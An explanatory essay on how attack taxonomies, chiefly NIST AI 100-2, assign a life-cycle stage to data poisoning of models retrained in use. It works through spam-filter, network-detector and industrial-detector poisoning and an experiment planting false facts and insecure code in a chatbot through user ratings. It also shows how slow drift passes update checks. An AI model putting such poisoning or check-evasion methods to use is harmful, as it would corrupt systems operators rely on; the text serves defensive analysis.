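# How attack taxonomies classify data poisoning of continually retrained machine-learning systems

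## What does "attack stage" mean when a model keeps being retrained?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts the examples a machine-learning system learns from. Security taxonomies sort attacks by properties such as the attacker's goal, the access the attacker needs and the stage of the system's life involved, and they usually place data poisoning in the training stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the non-profit MITRE, the software-security foundation OWASP and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA all publish taxonomies that cover it. The label "training" is easy to understand for a model that is trained once, but many operators keep retraining their models on data gathered in use, which makes it much less clear which moment "stage" refers to.

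### Training, deployment and tampering

Most machine-learning models are functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, write such a function as $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ the parameters. Training searches for values of $\theta$ that bring the outputs close to the right answers in a set of examples. For a spam filter, the examples are messages that someone has already marked as spam or legitimate. Deployment is live use, when the filter scores new mail as it arrives. NIST (2025) likewise distinguishes a training stage, in which a model is learned, from a deployment stage, in which it makes predictions on new data.

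*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of data poisoning in which a company wants to keep customers from seeing a rival's promotions. Without touching a customer's spam filter directly, the company floods the customer with spam that contains the rival's name. The filter comes to associate the name with spam and sends the rival's genuine mail to the junk folder.

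In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the model's parameters directly rather than through the training examples. Suppose several hospitals train a diagnostic model together, each sending parameter updates computed from its own records. A dishonest hospital can send updates that no records would have produced.

A backdoor is learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In an experiment that Cina and colleagues describe, a traffic-sign classifier mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Such a model does well on ordinary signs, so an accuracy test is unlikely to expose the problem. The term "backdoor" describes what the model has learned, whether the attacker put it there through the data or by altering the parameters.

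### Four ways a deployed model can change

The simplest arrangement is scheduled retraining on field data, meaning inputs and labels collected while the system is in use. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied an organisation that runs the open-source filter SpamBayes on all its users' mail. They assumed it retrains the filter periodically, for instance weekly, because both spam and legitimate mail change over time.

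In feedback-driven retraining, the new training data consists of users' responses, or of outcomes that the system helped to bring about. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that users see spam among their normal mail and may correct the filter, but are less likely to notice a good message in the spam folder. The filter's decisions therefore affect which corrections reach the next training set. With public webmail, some of the users supplying the labels may also be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose.

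Online learning updates the parameters as each new example or small batch arrives, without a retraining schedule. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned that this flexibility gives an adversary the chance to shape a prediction function that is always changing, and that gradual manipulation may be hard to detect.

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, compute updates locally on their own data, and a server combines the updates into a shared model.

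These four can overlap. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) classifies training in two separate ways, as offline or online and as centralised or distributed, with federated learning as the distributed case. A phone keyboard that retrained overnight on users' corrections, with each phone computing its own update, would be federated, scheduled and feedback-driven.

### One message and three dates

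Suppose an operator retrains a spam filter every Sunday. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack that would suit this filter, called "the spam foretold". A spammer plans a campaign with the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a harmless message built from the same words: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts individual words and ignores their order cannot tell the two messages apart.

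The harmless version arrives on Monday. Nobody marks it as spam, so it goes into the week's archive as legitimate mail. On Sunday the operator retrains the filter on the archive. The campaign starts the following week, and the unwanted mail gets through.

The scoring rule in SpamBayes, as Nelson and colleagues give it, makes the delay easy to see. Each word gets a raw spam score, which simplifies to

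$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

where $s$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of the legitimate messages that do. With invented figures, let there be 1,000 messages of each kind, and let "watch" occur in 40 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.80. Now the spammer gets 50 harmless-looking messages containing "watch" into the archive. After the refit there are 1,050 legitimate messages, 60 of them with the word, and the score drops to about 0.41. From Monday to Sunday it stays at 0.80, however many of the messages are waiting in the archive. (SpamBayes then smooths the raw scores and combines those of the most telling words, which changes the figures but not the timing.)

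The attack therefore has three dates. Injection time is when the attacker acts, here Monday. Learning time is when the parameters change as a result, here Sunday. Effect time is when the wrong output occurs, here some day in the following week. The order also matters to the attacker, because the filter has to retrain on the planted messages before the campaign begins. Barreno and colleagues name this as the attack's main limitation.

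Whether this would work on a real filter depends largely on who supplies the labels. Nelson and colleagues let their simulated attacker's mail enter the training set only as spam, so they studied the opposite harm, a filter that blocks legitimate messages. They noted that attack mail labelled as legitimate could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox. Huang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to count on users marking spam as legitimate in a filter for individuals or small organisations. The reworded watch message partly avoids this difficulty because it does not look like spam, although a suspicious reader might still report it.

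The gap between injection and learning depends on how the operator updates the model:

| Kind of updating | Injection time | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The attacker sends an input that the operator stores | The next refit, perhaps days or weeks later |
| Feedback-driven retraining | The attacker gives a false rating or correction, or tricks a user into one | The next refit that uses the feedback |
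| Online learning | The attacker sends an input | Almost at once |
| Federated learning | The attacker alters a client's data or its update | When the server combines the clients' updates |

Effect time can come at any point after learning time. A backdoor takes effect only when someone presents the trigger, which may be months later or never.

The stage of the spam attack depends on which event is used to date it. The filter is in live use on Monday, so by injection time this is a deployment attack. By learning time it is a training attack, and by effect time it is a deployment attack again. The stage also depends on the version of the filter, because Monday belongs to the deployment of this week's model and to the data collection for next week's. Writers do mix these three times. O'Reilly's *Known Security Risks of ML Systems*, a book chapter for practitioners, places the risk of poisoning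 in the data-ingestion phase and its effects in the training step. This sensibly separates injection from learning, but "effects" there means the change in the model, not the spam that later reaches someone's inbox.

### Why hazard analysts ask when a fault enters

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system can contribute to harm, and for controls that prevent them. Analysts of industrial equipment distinguish physical faults that occur randomly in time, such as wear, from systematic faults. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, gives errors in specification and design as examples of systematic faults. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its wording from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, defines the resulting failure as one tied deterministically to a cause. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operational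 procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. A note in the standard, quoted in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, adds that engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy but cannot do so for systematic failures.

Without a dependable failure rate, the analyst needs to know how and when a fault enters the system, because that is where a check can stop it. Design review catches some faults, tests before release catch others, and control of later changes has to catch the rest. The poisoned filter behaves like a system with a systematic fault, in that the same pitch will keep getting through and new hardware will not help. But this fault entered after release, through the operator's routine retraining. An analyst who reads "training" as "before release" will look for it in design review and pre-release tests instead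 of in the control of later changes.

### How influence over training became a stage

An earlier form of the division between training attacks and deployment attacks appears in a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, who sorted attacks along three axes: influence, specificity (one target or many) and security violation. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which "alter the training process through influence over the training data", from exploratory attacks, in which the attacker leaves the training process alone and probes the learner or analyses it offline to discover information. Neither definition specifies when the attack happens. The paper then discusses learners that train continuously and suggests that causative attacks on them may be easier.

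The wording of the 2010 paper more explicitly defines the axis by the attacker's influence, not by when the attack happens. Barreno and colleagues write that the axis "describes the capability of the attacker", meaning influence over the data used to construct the classifier. Their classifier may alternate between training and evaluation, retraining on old and new data together. They class the spam foretold attack as causative even though the planted message reaches a filter that is already in use.

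Time does enter the paper's mathematics, which model an attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning procedure $H$. An exploratory attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ that produces the evaluation data. A causative attacker chooses both $A_E$ and a procedure $A_T$ that shapes the training data. Each round consists of drawing the training set $X$, computing the classifier $f = H(X)$, drawing the evaluation data, and adding up the loss from the errors, in that order. The two classes cannot simply be two periods, because the causative attacker influences both training and evaluation. But training comes first within a round, so it is easy to read "controls the training data" as "attacks early". The paper also allows for an iterated game, in which the round repeats.

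Huang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2006 paper, kept its influence axis and still referred to stages, but they counted periodic retraining as part of training. They called iterative retraining perhaps the least well-understood aspect of learning in adversarial environments.

Later surveys were less careful with the distinction. Papernot and colleagues organised attacks by phase of the machine-learning pipeline and equated attacks at inference time, when the model is making predictions, with exploratory attacks, which "do not tamper with the targeted model". In the same paper, they observed that an adversary can slowly alter an online learner by submitting inputs at runtime, and that such attacks are common in spam and intrusion detection. Those inputs arrive during inference and do tamper with the model, so not all inference-time attacks are exploratory.

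*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) still defines the axis by influence: an attack is causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if the attacker can manipulate only test data. But it treats the two terms as other names for poisoning and evasion, which it places at training time and test time, and it says the 2006 paper categorised attacks "both at training and at test time". *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the phase as the heading. It lists testing-phase attacks, calls them exploratory, and cites Barreno and colleagues for the point that these attacks do not influence learning.

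This translation loses little for a model trained once, because anyone who wants to influence the training data has to do it before training ends. But some standard examples of poisoning involve models that are still learning while in use. Cina and colleagues describe development as a sequence in which the user collects data, trains the model, tests it and then deploys it, and the attacker can interfere during data collection and training. Their opening example, however, is a spam filter that goes wrong while its owner is using it, and another is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from the people it talked to.

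The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) records the phase an attack targets and, separately, the attacker's access to the training set: none, reading, adding or modifying. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that when malicious traffic evades a detector that learns online, the detector also learns to treat such traffic as legitimate, so the attack combines the training and inference phases. They still classify it as an inference attack, because the poisoning is usually a by-product and would usually succeed only if the evasion does.

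Assigning an attack to a phase by the attacker's main goal works for intruders whose first aim is to get past the system. It suits the spam example poorly, because the spammer gains nothing from Monday's message until the operator retrains the model. Under this convention, two attacks can both enter a model through traffic that the system accepted and then learned from, yet be assigned to different phases.

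## How does poisoning work when a model learns from its own use?

Poisoning a continually retrained system often requires no break-in, because the attacker can simply send it new data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) notes that outsiders usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new training data, for instance through the honeypots (decoy machines) that collect malware examples. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe this in terms of file permissions, where the attacker can "append" to the training data but cannot "write" to it.

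To do harm, the new example must get past any screening the operator applies and change the parameters in a direction that helps the attacker. These requirements conflict because an example that would shift the model a long way tends to look odd, and a detector that learns only from data it has accepted will leave it out. Much of the research is therefore about how far an attacker can move a model using only examples that look acceptable, and how many examples that takes.

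### Early attacks on worm signatures and spam filters

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack on programs that write signatures for computer worms. A signature generator such as Polygraph extracts patterns from a pool of suspicious network traffic, and other tools use those patterns to recognise the worm. An automatic classifier selects the traffic for the pool. The generator's designers had allowed for random mistakes by the classifier, but the attackers caused mistakes deliberately, by crafting traffic that was not the worm but that the classifier would still put in the pool. The generator could then no longer produce an accurate signature. The attack relies on a classifier that is prone to false alarms.

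Two years later, Nelson and colleagues measured how many attack emails it took to disable the SpamBayes spam filter. Each email contained a large part of the dictionary, so training on it as spam raised the spam scores of ordinary words. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails, or about 1%, were enough to make the filter useless to most people. The attack emails made up a much larger share of the text because they were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail.

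A narrower version of the attack aimed to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. When the attacker sent 300 emails and correctly guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. These experiments used cross-validation with filters trained on contaminated data, so they show the effect of a single retraining, not of repeated retraining.

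One defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact, tests how each new message affects the filter and excludes from training those that do substantial damage. The check runs between injection time and learning time, so the operator must store data before the filter learns from it.

### Poisoning a network detector gradually

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that monitors traffic volumes across a backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns along which the data vary most. Traffic that fits those patterns counts as normal, and a large departure raises an alarm. The data came from Abilene, a network with 12 main access points, and included 2,016 measurements a week.

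The attacker in this study plans to flood part of the network in a given week. The week before, the attacker sends junk traffic along the same route in varying amounts. The model fitted to that week's data then treats large swings in traffic on the route as normal. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

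Spreading the poisoning over several weeks was more effective for the amount of traffic added. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call a Boiling Frog strategy, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% from week to week and had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Each retraining made the next increase look less unusual. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) gives a fuller evaluation and a defence. Fitting the normal patterns with a more robust method than PCA makes the detector much harder to poison in this way.

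### How far can an attacker shift a detector?

Kloft and Laskov worked out the limits for a much simpler detector. It stores the average of its $n$ training points, the centre $c$, and raises an alarm for any new point $x$ that lies too far away:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \text{alarm if } \lVert x - c\rVert > r$$

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point outside the radius $r$, so they send points just inside the radius on the side facing the target. Each accepted point moves the centre slightly towards the target. Kloft and Laskov measure this progress as $D_i$, the distance the centre has moved towards the target after $i$ steps, in units of $r$.

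How fast the centre moves depends on what the detector forgets. If it keeps every point it has ever seen, each new one counts for less than the one before, and

$$D_i \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

If the detector keeps a fixed number of points, $n$, and drops an old one for each new one, then $i$ attack points move its centre by $D_i = i/n$ radii (on average, if it drops points at random). With 1,000 training points, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 attack points, compared with at least 19,000 if the detector keeps every point. But a detector that keeps every point becomes slow to adapt to real changes, and adapting to them is the reason for learning online.

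Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$, and that legitimate points make up the rest. The expected shift, for a detector with a fixed memory, is then

$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\,\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The term in square brackets rises towards 1, so the shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$, however long the attack lasts. The legitimate data keep pulling the centre back, and at that distance their pull balances the attacker's.

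Kloft and Laskov tested this using real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit against web servers. They calculated that an attacker would need between about 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit the predicted minimum was 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. That share would be hard to maintain on a busy public site, though perhaps not on a quiet one.

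They also had to place the attack in the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues. Their short summary of that taxonomy lists causative attacks under both training and deployment, which suits a detector that keeps training while it is deployed.

### A worked example of slow drift

The same reasoning applies to a detector that learns in weekly batches, and there it shows how a reasonable-looking check can miss an attack. Suppose the detector accepts points within radius $r$ of its centre $c$. Each week the operator computes a new centre, giving weight 0.8 to the old centre and 0.2 to the average of the new batch. Normal data average 0, which is also where the centre starts. The attacker supplies 10% of each batch and puts those points at the outer edge of the accepted region, at $c + r$, always on the same side. The batch average is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (c + r)$, so

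$$c_{\text{next}} = 0.8c + 0.2 \times 0.1\,(c + r) = 0.82c + 0.02r.$$

| Week | Distance from the original centre | Change since the week before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020r | 0.020r |
| 2 | 0.036r | 0.016r |
| 3 | 0.0498r | 0.013r |
| 4 | 0.061r | 0.011r |
| 5 | 0.070r | 0.009r |
| 10 | 0.096r | 0.003r |
| 20 | 0.109r | less than 0.001r |

The first step is the largest, and each later step is smaller. The centre approaches the point where $c = 0.82c + 0.02r$, which is $r/9$, or about $0.11r$. This is the limit $\nu/(1-\nu)$ for a 10% share. The weight of 0.2 affects only how quickly the centre gets there.

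Suppose the operator compares each new model with last week's and stops the update if the centre has moved by more than $0.03r$. This check never stops an update, because the centre never moves by more than $0.02r$ in a week. A check against the original model, with a tolerance of $0.05r$, narrowly passes the week 3 model and stops the update in week 4.

How much $0.11r$ matters depends on how close the real attacks lie to the boundary. In Kloft and Laskov's data, 5 of the 20 exploits typically lay less than $0.11r$ outside the boundary, so an attacker with a 10% share could eventually get those five accepted, but not the other fifteen.

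The example assumes an attacker who knows the current centre and can keep up the 10% share every week. It also assumes that the radius is fixed, that there is no sampling noise, and that the detector still accepts all normal data after its centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov drop the last of these assumptions in a second model, in which the operator suspends learning and restores a safe version if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The ceiling becomes

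$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)},$$

which for a limit of 0.5% raises $0.111r$ only to $0.117r$. To estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, they suggest holding new data back for a while, such as 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

The two checks depend most on the assumption that normal data do not shift over time. If the average of the normal data moves by $0.01r$ a week because the monitored process is ageing, and there is no attacker, the check against last week's model correctly raises no alarm. The check against the original model raises one in week 9, and the operator has to find out why. If the operator decides that the change is genuine and adopts the current model as the new reference, an attacker gets a new allowance of $0.05r$. The check against the original model is therefore more sensitive to slow poisoning, but it cannot by itself distinguish poisoning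 from ordinary change.

### Detectors that follow a changing plant

Sensor data from industrial plants drifts over time. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites earlier work on two datasets recorded at different times in the same test plant. The data had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older set was useless. Operators therefore retrain such detectors on recent readings.

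The detectors in this study were autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold $\tau$ for a whole window of readings.

The attacker controls one or more sensors and can make them report false values. The eventual aim might be to report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the plant keeps pumping and the tank overflows. An unpoisoned detector would notice, so the attacker first feeds in milder distortions and waits for the operator to retrain. Kravchik and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

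$$\min_{D_p}\; L(Y^a, w^\star) \quad\text{where}\quad w^\star = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of poisoned readings, $w^\star$ is the set of parameters the detector learns from the clean and poisoned data together, and $Y^a$ is the later attack that the attacker wants the detector to miss. These three quantities belong to injection time, learning time and effect time, respectively. Two further conditions require that neither poisoned nor normal readings trigger an alarm.

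The main test used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore, and simulated seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level. It ran each attack against four versions of the detector, which used shorter or longer stretches of the signal. The simpler of the two poisoning methods, which moves the readings towards the target in steps, succeeded in 25 of the 28 cases and needed between 1 and 39 poisoned samples. The other method, which works backwards through the training process to calculate the best change, succeeded in 20.

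Each sample here is a long stretch of signal. On artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as there was original training data. Kravchik and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors have some inherent robustness, since a long attack gives operators more time to notice it, and the plant may drift in the meantime and undo the attacker's progress. The choice of network also limited the attack, because its last layer could output only values between −1 and 1. Even with unlimited time, an attacker could not teach it to accept arbitrary readings.

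Several defences made poisoning harder. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the number of samples needed and made some attacks fail. On the SWaT data, the threshold could be lowered to 0.05 before false alarms appeared. Using longer stretches of signal also made poisoning harder, but lowered the detection score by 2–4%. In one artificial test, poisoning a pair of detectors, one using short stretches and one using long ones, took 62 poisoned samples, compared with 8 and 5 for the two detectors separately.

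Unlike recorded data, however, a plant reacts to an attack, because the control system in this scenario receives the same false readings as the detector and adjusts valves and pumps accordingly. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the work on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. The controllers' reactions changed other signals, which could set off the detector, and the poisoned readings could also shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The researchers had to build one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict when it would shut down.

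With those in place, they successfully poisoned the detector for all four attacks they had designed, using 4 to 11 samples. Without poisoning, the attacks had caused 73 to 349 alerts. After poisoning, three caused none, and the fourth caused alerts only immediately before the plant shut down, too late to be of use.

The attacker in these experiments knows nearly everything about the detector. When Kravchik and colleagues removed some of that knowledge, poison computed for one autoencoder often still worked on another that processed longer stretches of signal. It failed in all 70 configurations against a detector with a different network design, although it reduced that detector's reconstruction error by a similar amount. The 2022 experiments are good evidence that a well-informed attacker can poison a detector through a single sensor, but they provide less evidence about an attacker who has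 to guess what the detector is. They also show that false readings during the poisoning phase can physically disturb the plant before the detector has learned anything from them.

### Language models that learn from ratings

With a spam filter or a sensor, the attacker writes the training example, but a chatbot's users cannot do this if the company trains only on ratings of the chatbot's own answers. The company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for preference tuning, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could still plant false information through these ratings.

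Each training example has a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a rating $f$, which is 1 or −1. The attacker chooses $x$ and $f$, but the model generates $y$. The attacker therefore words the prompt so that the model picks at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the false one whenever it appears and disapproves the true one. The randomness matters because the attacker can't approve a false statement that the model never produces, and approving one that it always produces would change the model little.

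Most of the experiments used a tuning method called KTO, which minimises

$$\text{the average of}\quad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta f\,(d - z)\big), \qquad d = \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{start}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{tuned}}$ is the probability that the tuned model gives the response, and $p_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability for a reference copy, so $d$ measures how much more likely tuning has made the response. The baseline $z$ measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference overall, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. For an approved response, the loss falls as $d$ rises, so training makes that response more likely.

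Hillel and colleagues tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated responses, 200 of them poisoned. One false claim was about an invented animal called a wag. Before tuning, the model picked the false one of two statements about wags 5% of the time. After tuning, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question itself. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the problem.

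A model that guessed between two options would score 50%, so the 51% could mean that the model had become unsure about wags without adopting the false claim. The effect mostly disappeared on open-ended questions, which are a stricter test. For the invented animals and for false financial news, the model went back to its earlier answers in tests with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

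Insecure code was easier to plant than false facts. After tuning with 200 poisoned ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to increase how often a model does something it can already do than to make it contradict facts it has learned. If so, teaching a model bad practices would be more practical for an attacker than teaching it false facts.

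The results also varied with the tuning method. Under DPO, a method that compares pairs of responses, the model chose the false statement in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The 11% is far below the 51% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable. The DPO result still suggests that the weakness is not confined to one method.

For multiple-choice questions about false financial news, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. The model agreed with the false headlines 34% of the time before any poisoning. It still agreed 73% of the time when the poisoned ratings were mixed with a hundred times as many ordinary ones, 10,000 in all. In the drifting detector, by contrast, the attacker's share limits how far the centre can move, because every legitimate point pulls it back. Ordinary ratings of a chatbot mostly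 concern other subjects, so they do little to correct a false claim about the stock market. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction while the clean ones push in unrelated directions. If this holds for larger systems, an operator cannot count on a growing user base to dilute an attack.

It is uncertain how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot, because the experiments simulated the feedback logs and companies may filter ratings in ways that outsiders cannot see. The researchers tried the random-choice prompt on GPT-5, which produced the planted statement 43% of the time, but this tested only the attacker's first step and involved no retraining.

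### Continual learning and adaptation at test time

How long poisoning lasts depends on how the model discounts old data. In the drift example, if the attacker stops sending data, the weekly update becomes $c_{\text{next}} = 0.8c$. A centre that had reached $0.11r$ is back within $0.05r$ after four weeks. The operator may never learn of the attack, and would find nothing wrong if they inspected the current model later.

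Continual learning methods train one model on a succession of tasks or datasets without starting again from scratch. Neural networks trained this way tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which continual learning aims to prevent. Some methods do this by keeping a store of earlier examples and mixing them into later training. If a poisoned example gets into the store, the model can learn from it again at every update, and cleaning the newest batch of data would not remove it.

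In test-time adaptation, a model learns from the inputs it is currently processing. It might, for instance, recalculate what counts as a typical input from each batch before giving its answers. Suppose a monitor flags any reading more than 5 units above the average of its batch of ten. Eight readings are 20, a faulty machine's reading is 27, and an attacker controls the last. If the attacker sends 20, the average is 20.7 and the monitor flags the faulty machine. If the attacker sends 50, the average rises to 23.7. The monitor then flags the attacker's reading but misses the fault, because 27 is no longer more than 5 units above the average.

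Here the attacker injects the data, the model learns from it, and the attack takes effect within one batch, while the system is in live use. The attacker's reading is an ordinary input that also changes how the model treats the other inputs. If the monitor discards the average afterwards, the next batch is unaffected and no poisoned model remains to be found. If it carries part of the average forward, the error can build up from batch to batch, as it did in the weekly detector.

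## Where does NIST AI 100-2 place poisoning of a model in use?

NIST AI 100-2 places all poisoning in the training stage, even when the model is already in use. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and its current edition dates from March 2025. NIST wants other standards and practice guides to build on its terms, so many people will probably encounter the stage label without reading the document. They will miss two passages that explain the timing better than the label does. Both passages describe attackers who poison systems through data collected in use.

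### The five axes

NIST classifies attacks by five properties. The table applies them to the spam attack described earlier, in which a harmless message containing the word "watch" prepares the filter for a later campaign.

| Axis | Possible values | The "watch" message |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative AI | Predictive |
| Life-cycle stage in which the attacker mounts the attack | Training or deployment | Training, under NIST's rule for poisoning |
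| Attacker's goal | Disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy or, for generative AI, enabling misuse | Violating integrity, since chosen messages get through |
| Attacker's capabilities | Six kinds of control or access | Control of some training data, but not of its labels |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (gray-box) or minimal (black-box) | Partial: the spammer knows that the filter counts words |

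The stage is harder to assign than the table suggests. NIST classifies an attack by the stage in which it is "mounted", which most naturally refers to injection time (Monday, in the spam example) and would make this a deployment attack. But NIST also has a rule that poisoning attacks "occur during the ML training stage", which makes the same message a training attack. It explains that in the deployment stage the model is already trained, and the attacker is mainly left with evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it) and attacks on privacy.

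NIST presents training and deployment as the two stages that research "predominantly" considers, which leaves room for other cases. It comes closest to assigning an attack two separate times when it discusses attacks on availability, which may start in either stage but whose effects people typically feel in deployment. This separates when an attacker injects the data from when the attack takes effect, but omits when the model learns from the data.

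In the chapter on predictive AI, the stage axis also includes the learning method. The chapter lists six methods: supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised, reinforcement, federated and ensemble learning. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by the document's first-listed author, lists the same six. Neither list includes online learning or repeated retraining, although such a list would be a natural place to record how often a model learns.

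### How the glossary defines the two stages

NIST's glossary defines the training stage as the stage in which "a model learns parameters that minimize its error against an objective function", a formula that measures how wrong the model is. In the deployment stage, the model is "deployed into a live or real-world environment for use".

The first definition depends on what the model is doing and the second on where it is, so a model can meet both at once. The detector that Kloft and Laskov studied moves its centre a little after each web request it accepts. While it guards a live server it is in the deployment stage. It is also adjusting its parameters to new data, which puts it in the training stage. (It even has an objective function, because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the training data.)

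NIST's main text describes deployment more narrowly, as running the model on "new, unlabeled data samples to generate predictions". An email fits this description when it arrives, but a user may later mark it as spam. NIST has no term for the step that then turns the email into a labelled example for the next training set.

The glossary also has no entry for online learning or retraining. It mentions retraining in two other entries, on removing the influence of particular data from a trained model and on letting a model look things up in a separate store of documents, but only as something these techniques may make unnecessary. An analyst has to work out from the definitions of the stages whether updating a live model counts as training, deployment or both.

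The glossary's entry for data poisoning describes a poisoning attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, but it doesn't specify when the attack occurs. The difficulty comes from the broader entry on poisoning attacks, in which the adversary "interferes with a model during its training stage".

### Industrial detectors and updated services

Section 2.3.1 of AI 100-2 discusses detectors, like those that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned, that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. NIST explains that retraining these detectors on data from the running plant lets an attacker imitate the signals of corrupted sensors "at training time", so that the detector misses real attacks "at deployment time".

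That account covers injection, learning and effect, but NIST uses "training time" for both injection, when the attacker sends false readings to a working detector, and learning, when the detector is later retrained.

NIST classifies the attack as availability poisoning, which it says typically degrades a model on all samples. It adds that operators can usually detect such attacks by monitoring standard measures like accuracy, because the damage is so large. This advice could mislead the operator of an industrial detector. In the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, the attacker wanted the detector to miss one planned attack without causing false alarms, so an operator who tracked false alarms might see nothing wrong. The attack seems to better fit NIST's description of targeted poisoning, which changes a model's predictions on a few chosen samples and which NIST calls "notoriously challenging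 to defend against".

Section 2.3.5, on poisoning in the real world, lists incidents involving a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service. NIST comments that the attackers prepared their samples after the first release, "counting on the fact that models are continuously updated". This is the document's clearest statement that poisoning can begin after release. NIST treats the incidents as a warning about online learning, a term it applies both to a chatbot that updated in real time and to services whose operators kept updating them with newly received samples.

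The same section opens by saying that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process, but the attackers it goes on to describe had no such control. They talked to a chatbot, sent emails and submitted files, as any member of the public could. In its own list of attacker capabilities, NIST also requires only control of a subset of the training data, and elsewhere it reports that an attacker with limited funds could control part of the public datasets that developers use.

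The claim makes more sense for a model that a developer trains privately on a fixed dataset. Poisoning a model that learns in use can also be difficult, but the obstacle is the amount of data the attacker must supply. The attacker that Kloft and Laskov studied had to supply a substantial share of the traffic and keep doing so. An analyst who thinks the obstacle is access to the training process might consider a system safe because its training server is locked down, even though it retrains on messages from strangers.

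### What the attacker has to control

NIST's capability axis has six entries for predictive AI: control of the training data, the testing data, the model, or its source code; query access; and a restriction called "label limit". Under a label limit, the attacker can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but the labels come from anti-virus signatures.

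These entries suit continually retrained systems better than the stage does, because "training data control" does not depend on when the attacker has it. They also break some attacks into parts. Backdoor attacks, according to NIST, are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. The stop-sign example shows why:

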